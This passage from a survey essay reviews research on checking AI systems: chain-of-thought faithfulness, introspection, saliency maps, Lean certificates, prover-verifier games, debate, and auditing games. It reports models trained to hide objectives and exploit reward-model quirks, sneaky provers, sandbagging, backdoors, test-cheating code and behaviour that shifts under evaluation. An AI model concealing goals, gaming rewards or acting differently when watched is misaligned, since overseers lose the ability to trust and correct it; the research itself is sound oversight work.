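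In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without writing, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough to pass, which is a more lenient standard than the one in the hint experiments. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7, the text passes because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

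METR then tested whether another model could tell from the text alone that a clue had been used. This model caught 99.3 per cent of such cases and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. It did almost as well on clues that were easy enough to use without writing about them, so an influence can be detectable from a text that doesn't acknowledge it. As with the neuron labels, though, false alarms would far outnumber real cases if clues were rare. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, and it acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

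Dhoot and colleagues checked Emmons's result on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could answer correctly, with a hint towards a wrong answer. The simple hint stated this answer in a tag, while the complex one gave a calculation that led to it. They measured

Δ = (share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it) − (share where it picks that answer with no hint)

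A model that gives the wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions without a hint, and follows the hint without mentioning it on 43 per cent, has a Δ of 0.38. GPT-5.5 had this Δ with simple hints, the highest of any model. With complex hints, its Δ fell to 0.05, and most other models fell close to zero. The clearest exception was a Qwen model at 0.17, although it received a different kind of complex hint.

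This supports Emmons, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to hide the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model may also be less inclined to follow a hint when it has to write out what it is doing. The tasks that require written steps also vary by model. Most of the models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. Most models could solve logic puzzles in a single pass, but two open models could not. A bank that relied on written steps would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model.

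In these experiments the models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they did not need to. The rate at which a model followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 per cent for any type of hint, including hints that the model could decode silently. Dhoot and colleagues conjecture that training has made this a habit. If so, training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning could remove the habit. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor.

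Even where the text contributes to the answer, a reader may not be able to see which parts did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by letting a model continue many times from the same point:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of reaching the final answer from the text s so far, Q is the probability after step a is added, and A is the difference that the step makes. In one solution to a geometry problem, two sentences look equally important but had different effects. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which left the probability unchanged. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent, because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

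Language models that read the solutions and judged which steps were important did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Du and colleagues then trained a model for this task. It became fairly good at finding the important steps in solutions with wrong answers but remained poor at finding them in solutions with right answers. The experiments cover only small Qwen models on mathematics, and people might judge the steps better than the language models did. Still, someone who reads a plausible solution can check whether each step is valid without learning which steps the model needed.

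A hint's influence may also be detectable before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

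### Can a model observe its own states?

If models could observe their own internal states, people might not need probes to read them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes up this possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out his four criteria for an introspective report:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
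- It depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The influence runs inside the model. Noticing something odd in text that the model has already written doesn't count.
- The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state directly into words.

Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails the first test, if the tracing is right. An account can also be correct and fail the second. A model may truthfully write that it is a transformer because it learned this from its training data, without having examined anything. If the bank's model reports that it ignored the district, that report could likewise be true without the model having examined anything. To find out, the auditor would have to change the model's internal use of the district and see whether the report changed with it.

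Lindsey tested this kind of dependence with *concept injection*. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for some concept to the model's internal state and asks the model whether it notices anything. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists several studies in which large models did notice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this demonstrates introspection. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the input. The models may therefore have detected something unusual without detecting where it was.

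Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well. If the bank's model reported a strong internal signal for high debt, a program given only the application form could make the same report, because the form states the debt.

The mechanistic study rules out one of these alternative explanations. Its experimenters changed the hidden states but kept the visible text the same, and the reports still changed, so the models can't have got the information by reading. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. It describes a model that, after fine-tuning, predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations in a way that suggests access to inside information. In another experiment, models' judgements of whether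 sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. Even the positive results mostly concern states that an experimenter has inserted or can measure. An auditor would ask a harder question, namely which of several ordinary influences produced a particular refusal.

### Explanations from outside the network

Networks that classify images don't write reasons, so people have built separate tools to explain their outputs. The most familiar tool is the *saliency map*, a picture that shows which parts of an image the output was most sensitive to. In its simplest form, each pixel gets the brightness

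Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the network's score for its answer and xᵢ is the value of the pixel. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, illustrates this with a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for which the explanation is just the two weights. While the three-input unit from the beginning is active, its map would likewise show 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5. On the second set of inputs, its sum was −1.2 and its activation was zero. A small change to any input would leave the activation at zero, so the map would be blank, even though the large second input kept the unit off. The map correctly shows sensitivity to small changes, but people asking for the cause don't always mean that.

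Some later methods modify this calculation to get cleaner pictures. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to the weights. A second test retrained the network on shuffled labels to check whether the maps depended on the relation between images and answers.

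A map can look like an explanation without depending on the network's weights, because images have structure of their own. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the randomisation test, repeats Adebayo's warning that the output of an edge detector may look coherent but have nothing to do with the network's decision. On a knee x-ray, such a map would neatly outline the bones even if the network had never learned what arthritis is, and a radiologist might conclude from it that the network had looked at the joint.

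Later work narrowed the finding. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result also depends on the images and the task. The researchers used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

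The second experiment is more informative than the original test because it checks whether the map highlights the right object as well as whether it changes with the weights. A method could respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the picture. The researchers could check this only because they had built the task and knew which object determined the label. Nobody has a correct map to compare with for an ordinary x-ray, and a radiologist who approves of the highlighted area may only be confirming that a radiologist would look there.

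## Can a conclusion be checked without understanding the system that reached it?

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, propose checking AI systems' conclusions the way people check each other's, by questioning them. A radiologist who doubts a colleague's reading of an x-ray, for example, asks which marks on the film support the diagnosis and whether it would stand if the patient had once broken the same bone. People trust one another without inspecting the roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Chater and Myers think this trust depends on being able to challenge the reasons people give, rather than on taking those reasons at face value, because people often misreport the reasons for their own choices.

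Their argument is strongest for conclusions whose evidence anyone can examine directly. For example, the clerk confirmed the bank's refusal by doing the division. Such a check takes no longer for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters than for a unit with three inputs. It works even if the owner keeps the weights secret, and it still works after the model is updated, because each new answer comes with its own evidence.

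Chater and Myers acknowledge that the comparison with people has limits. We trust other people's reasons partly because their minds are built like ours, and we can't assume this of a language model. A capable system might also answer consistently however much we question it, yet still be unreliable or trying to deceive us. Questioning can therefore replace inspection only where a bad reason would fail the test, which is easiest to guarantee when the test is a calculation.

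### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a program reports that 2021 is not a prime number. A person could confirm this by dividing 2021 by each prime in turn, but would have to try thirteen primes before reaching 43, the first that divides it evenly. If the program also reports that 2021 = 43 × 47, the person only has to multiply the two factors. The factors are a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets anyone check an answer by a simple procedure without trusting its source.

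A certificate can even show that something does not exist. Suppose a manager wants to divide 30 employees between two offices so that nobody shares an office with someone they have quarrelled with. There are more than a billion ways to divide them. A program reports that none works and lists five quarrels as proof: Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with David, David with Eva, and Eva with Ana. If Ana goes to the first office, Ben must go to the second, Carla to the first, David to the second and Eva to the first, which puts Eva with Ana wherever the other 25 employees go.

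Mathematicians would draw this as a graph, with employees as points and quarrels as lines, and ask whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. The five quarrels form an *odd cycle*, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. A graph can be two-coloured if and only if it contains no odd cycle, so a correct program can always support its answer with either a colouring or an odd cycle.

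In a 2011 survey, Ross McConnell and colleagues call programs of this kind *certifying algorithms*. For an input x, the program returns an answer y and a certificate w, and a separate checker C examines all three. Someone has to prove once that

if C(x, y, w) accepts, then y is a correct answer for x

After that, errors in the program that found y cannot lead a user to accept a wrong answer. At worst, the program fails to produce a certificate that passes. This precaution is useful even for software written by experts. An early program in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, tested whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines, and it wrongly rejected some graphs that can.

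For some true answers, nobody knows how to write a short certificate. If the manager had three offices and the program reported that no arrangement worked, a loop of quarrels would not in general prove the report correct, and nobody has found a kind of short certificate that always would.

George Necula (1997) extended the idea from single answers to the behaviour of whole programs. With *proof-carrying code*, someone who wants to run a program on another person's computer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the owner's safety rules, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof has to show, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rules. A language model could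 write both the program and the proof. The owner would then have a guarantee that the program obeys the safety rules on every input, but no guarantee about the model.

### What Lean checks in a mathematical proof

AI companies already publish certificates for mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program checks every step by fixed rules. A reader who trusts this core does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even follow the argument. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, the results filled 249 pages and each came with a Lean proof. Lean allows "sorry" in place of a step that has not been proved, but Quartz (2026) reported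 that these proofs contained no such placeholders.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the intended claim. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 1,000 − 1,290 equals 0. Using these numbers, someone could prove that an applicant's income minus her debt payments is never negative. The proof would be valid, but the bank could learn nothing from it about whether she can afford the loan. To notice the problem, a reader has to know both Lean's conventions and what the bank wanted to find out. Checking a statement is usually less work than checking a hundred-page proof, although the definitions behind a short statement can be long.

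A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean had confirmed the theorem, but a reader who assumed it had also confirmed the written proof would have accepted a mistake.

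Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean proof of OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. At another step the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case the Lean proof certifies the theorem but not the written argument that mathematicians would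 read to learn why it is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42 per cent of the main results have certificates, in the form of Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

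OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more, some of them to repair proofs or correct claims. Lean would not have accepted an argument that relied on the wrong sign, so the model would have had to repair it or find another.

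Without a Lean proof, an expert has to read the manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a formal verification. The mathematician Melissa Lee says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

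A quick reading by experts isn't enough either. In February 2026, AI systems attempted ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned some solutions that had at first looked credible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

When a result has no certificate, it also matters how often the model failed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose it solves 200 of these and writes a convincing but false proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,800. Then 76 of its 276 convincing proofs, more than a quarter, are false. A certificate removes this worry, because a reader can check 43 × 47 however often the model failed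 on other problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

In late October OpenAI reported that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof because the company has kept it unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

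### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Most of what people ask language models has no formal proof, but engineers can train a model to give reasons that are easier to check. Training only for correct answers can have the opposite effect. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this by training models against each other on school mathematics problems with known answers:

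1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

If v is the verifier's score for a solution, the rewards in simplified form are:

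| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | v | 0 |
| Sneaky prover | 0 | v |

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. The researchers then gave solutions to people with little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

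The second of these results is a reason for caution, because the verifier had trained on sneaky solutions and learned to resist them, but the people had not. The two changes in human accuracy also don't show by themselves that people became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, since both changes could occur if people simply became more trusting. For example, if they first accept 70 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, and later accept 85 and 45 per cent, their accuracy rises from 70 to 85 per cent on correct solutions and falls from 70 to 55 per cent on incorrect ones. On an equal mixture of the two, it stays at 70 per cent.

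Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. It also requires problems whose answers the trainers already know, so for harder questions they have to hope that the clear writing carries over.

### Two systems that argue in front of a judge

A person who might miss the flaw in a persuasive solution could use a second system to look for it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns defending different answers, a person decides which has won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

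Suppose the applicant's file has 600 pages and the judge has no time to read it. One system argues that the refusal is correct because she owes 1,290 euros a month. The other replies that, according to page 212, she has paid off a loan of 240 euros a month, which lowers her payments to 1,050 euros and her ratio to 35 per cent. The first answers that the final payment bounced, citing page 213. The judge can decide after reading those two pages, provided each system would have found and used any page that helped its side.

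In theory, debate can settle questions for which nobody knows a short certificate. If one side claims that no arrangement of the employees in three offices works, the other can refute this by producing one that does. If a sufficiently capable opponent can't, the judge has reason to accept the claim. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. That class includes working out who wins certain complicated board games if both sides play perfectly.

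Real debaters have limited computing power, but in the original theory the honest side might need an impossible amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses a number that grows exponentially. For a problem of size 50, a number of steps that grows with the cube of the size is 125,000, while one that doubles with each unit of size is 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

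Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found another difficulty in 2020, in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps without knowing which one is wrong. The honest opponent knows there must be an error but can't find it either. If one step in a thousand is false and the opponent can only guess, it will pick the false step in about one debate in a thousand. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in "Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate" (2025). It ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change its conclusion.

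### How often judges get the answer right

The only experiment in the 2018 proposal used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image, which the two debaters chose. Later experiments used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two copies of a language model defended different answers. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge could check each quotation without reading the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and compared their judges with judges who heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

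| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sees six pixels | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Language model, debates between models | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| People, debates between models | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| People, debates between people | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as the theory predicts. But these judges' main disadvantage was that they couldn't read the text, and a few genuine quotations could make up for that. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic and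 similar questions, debate had mixed results against the judge answering alone.

Experiments in 2025 also had mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues had AI systems debate disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already had strong views. People judged the claims about 10 per cent more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, although those who began as sceptics gained less. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied oversight of AI systems by much weaker overseers. For a gap of 400 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 52 per cent of cases in a debate game and 10 per cent in a game about finding backdoors in code.

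Some papers challenge the debate method itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, disputes in its title that an honest debater is sufficient. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines the effect of presentation. Language models wrote its debates under instructions that fixed the evidence and conclusion of each turn and let only the style vary. If judges reach different verdicts on two versions that differ only in this way, the wording must be the reason.

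AI systems are already very good at presentation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The advantage seems to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

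A persuasive argument can be unsound, so this result is a serious objection to trusting a single AI adviser. Its implications for debate are less clear, because an equally skilled opponent can answer each point. But a judge who receives forty claims from each side can't check them all and may decide by impression. A debate could limit the debaters to short messages, as the researchers did, and use a program to check their quotations, as Khan's did. Neither measure helps when the debaters disagree about what the facts imply.

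### What a good record can justify

When nobody can check an answer, people often rely on the record of whoever gave it. In a 2018 paper on computer simulations, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that such trust can be justified even if no one understands the process in detail. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, a person may believe a result if the method that produced it is mostly correct. Evidence that a method is reliable can come from tests, agreement with independent models, its history of success and failure, and expert judgement.

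Alex John London (2019) defends a similar position on medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and trials can show that a treatment works even when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors have also used treatments that did not work because the theories behind them were plausible. London therefore thinks that careful testing of accuracy should count for more than explanations, which is nearly the opposite of Rudin's case for readable models.

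The main objection is that a record covers only the conditions in which someone compiled it. Suppose the bank's network gives the right answer for 99 per cent of employed applicants and 79 per cent of self-employed ones. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, it is right 98 per cent of the time. If the bank then opens a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the rate there is only 89 per cent, although the network has not changed. The bank could have predicted this by keeping separate records for the two groups. It can't predict the effect of a difference it has not thought of, or of a change absent from its data, such as a recession.

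Durán and Formanek can reply that reliability depends on more than past success, since their criteria include tests under varied conditions and expert judgement. This reply works when experts know which conditions matter. A doctor can ask whether a trial included patients with kidney disease because doctors know how kidneys affect drugs. For a neural network, the relevant condition could be a detail that no expert would think to vary, like the change of year that triggered the backdoor in Hubinger's experiment.

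Supporters of debate face the same problem. Irving and colleagues state that debate does not address changes in the kind of input a system receives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what else developers would have to show before relying on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. First, the agent must have become good at debate. Second, success at debate must mean that the agent is mostly honest. Third, it must not become much less honest once in use, which developers would try to ensure by continuing to train it. Fourth, the setting must tolerate some errors. No single debate can establish the second and third conditions, because they concern the agent's general behaviour.

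### From correct answers to hidden tendencies

A certificate can be better evidence for claim (a), that an answer is correct, than anything a person could learn by inspecting the network. Without one, debates and good records can still make a correct answer more likely, though how much depends on the task.

None of this establishes claim (b), about how the system produced the answer. OpenAI has said that nearly all of the 722 manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. A Lean proof of every theorem would not verify OpenAI's account, because the proof would be equally valid if a team of people had helped.

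Certificates can support some claims of type (c), about behaviour over a range of inputs, if people refuse every answer without one. The bank's separate calculation of the debt ratio works this way, as would a check of any other rule that a program can apply to each answer. Such checks can't guarantee that the network treats two districts equally, because equal treatment depends on many answers taken together.

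Checking conclusions mostly can't establish claim (d), that the system has no hidden tendency. If a phrase in the letter moved an applicant to the front of the queue, every loan the bank paid out could still meet the rule, and every certificate would pass. The phrase would affect only the order of the applications, which nobody had asked the checker to examine. The bank could add a check on the order once it thought of it, but any other effect it had overlooked would still go unchecked.

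Debate does a little better because it gives an opponent a reason to search for such a phrase, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

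## Do people who look inside find what they would otherwise miss?

When auditors find no hidden tendencies in a model, that is stronger evidence that it has none if they have shown they can find such tendencies. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do with an ordinary commercial model.

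### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game at Anthropic and described it in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025). Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second network meant to score answers as human raters would. If the reward model has a quirk, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model can earn reward by exploiting it. Marks's group trained a model on invented documents describing about fifty such quirks, then trained it to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

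Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

We can't tell from the game how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, while the fourth had neither. The data included documents describing the flaw, which were a very large clue. Even the internal evidence drew on these documents. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on them.

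Prompts alone could also have revealed the objective. An auditor can make a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or complete a passage about an assistant in the third person. Marks's group found that 1.2 per cent of samples from the first method and 11.4 per cent from the second contained information about the quirks. At those rates, a hundred samples from the first method or ten from the second have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one that does. But both methods require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give.

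The replication used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After concealment training, the model revealed almost nothing under either method. The researchers then turned to a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, and looked at the 20 features most active where the assistant's reply begins. One of these fired on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a quirk, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals or recommending a film.

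An auditor would want to find a single feature that connects so many odd habits, but in the original Llama this feature fired mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have described those habits. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and used prompts from the model's own training set. They did not run a new game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

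### Fifty-six models, thirteen sets of tools

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

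The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made it possible to repeat the game more than 11,000 times. In each run the agent could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
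| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internals helped the agent on only one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models that had the same training against confessing but had learned from sample conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the internal tools than without them.

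In some cases, looking inside made a large difference that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that only use prompts did better still, with the agent identifying the behaviour in 15 runs with each.

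Another model gave researchers at Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped to find this, probably because several of them were used on the model's states during 50 general questions, where a behaviour that depends on who is asking may not show up. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this hint. Similarly, an auditor who examined the bank's network only on applications from one district could miss how it treats applications from another.

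The comparison measures how well engineers have packaged each tool as well as what the tool can reveal. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, the three best methods in the table did no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent also failed to use some of the internal evidence it was shown. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent because it made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those.

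Conversation may not reveal some flaws at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied five models, some of which had learned to hide what they could do. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' account of that study, prompting alone was not enough to identify the models that were hiding abilities. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that inspecting the models' internals would have worked.

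In the second part of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output, then used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind similarly found that autoencoders did less well than probes, but neurons need neither labelled examples nor a second network.

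Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. This is a good method when a clean earlier version exists, but it can't help find a tendency that the earlier version already had.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 examined a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The answers showed the fault but not its cause. The auditors used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the model's internal state at one token into a paragraph of plain prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these paragraphs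 repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian.

One prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained why the model answered in Russian, but it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The paragraphs also led them to look in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Training on such pairs could teach a model to guess the user's native language and reply in it.

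Here the internal evidence changed the diagnosis, and a person could confirm the new one by reading the data. Nobody repeated the investigation without the tool, so we don't know whether a direct search for mixed languages would have found the faulty pairs as quickly.

The same audit also found that, in some tests, the paragraphs described Claude as believing it was being evaluated, although Claude had not written this. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act with real customers. The researchers can't directly check what Claude believed, so they checked whether the paragraphs changed as accurate ones should. The paragraphs mentioned evaluation more often on test conversations than on real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

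Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that were auditing the model from Marks's game. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents without the tool, and they could find it without access to the training data. According to the paper, success in earlier work had depended on that access. This result is the best evidence so far that inspecting a model's internals can help on its own, although the comparison covers only one planted flaw.

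### When people can see the workings

The readers in most of these experiments were specialists or machines. Anthropic's introduction for a general audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret the output of older tools, such as sparse autoencoders, with care. Non-specialists might do better with a model simple enough to need no interpretation.

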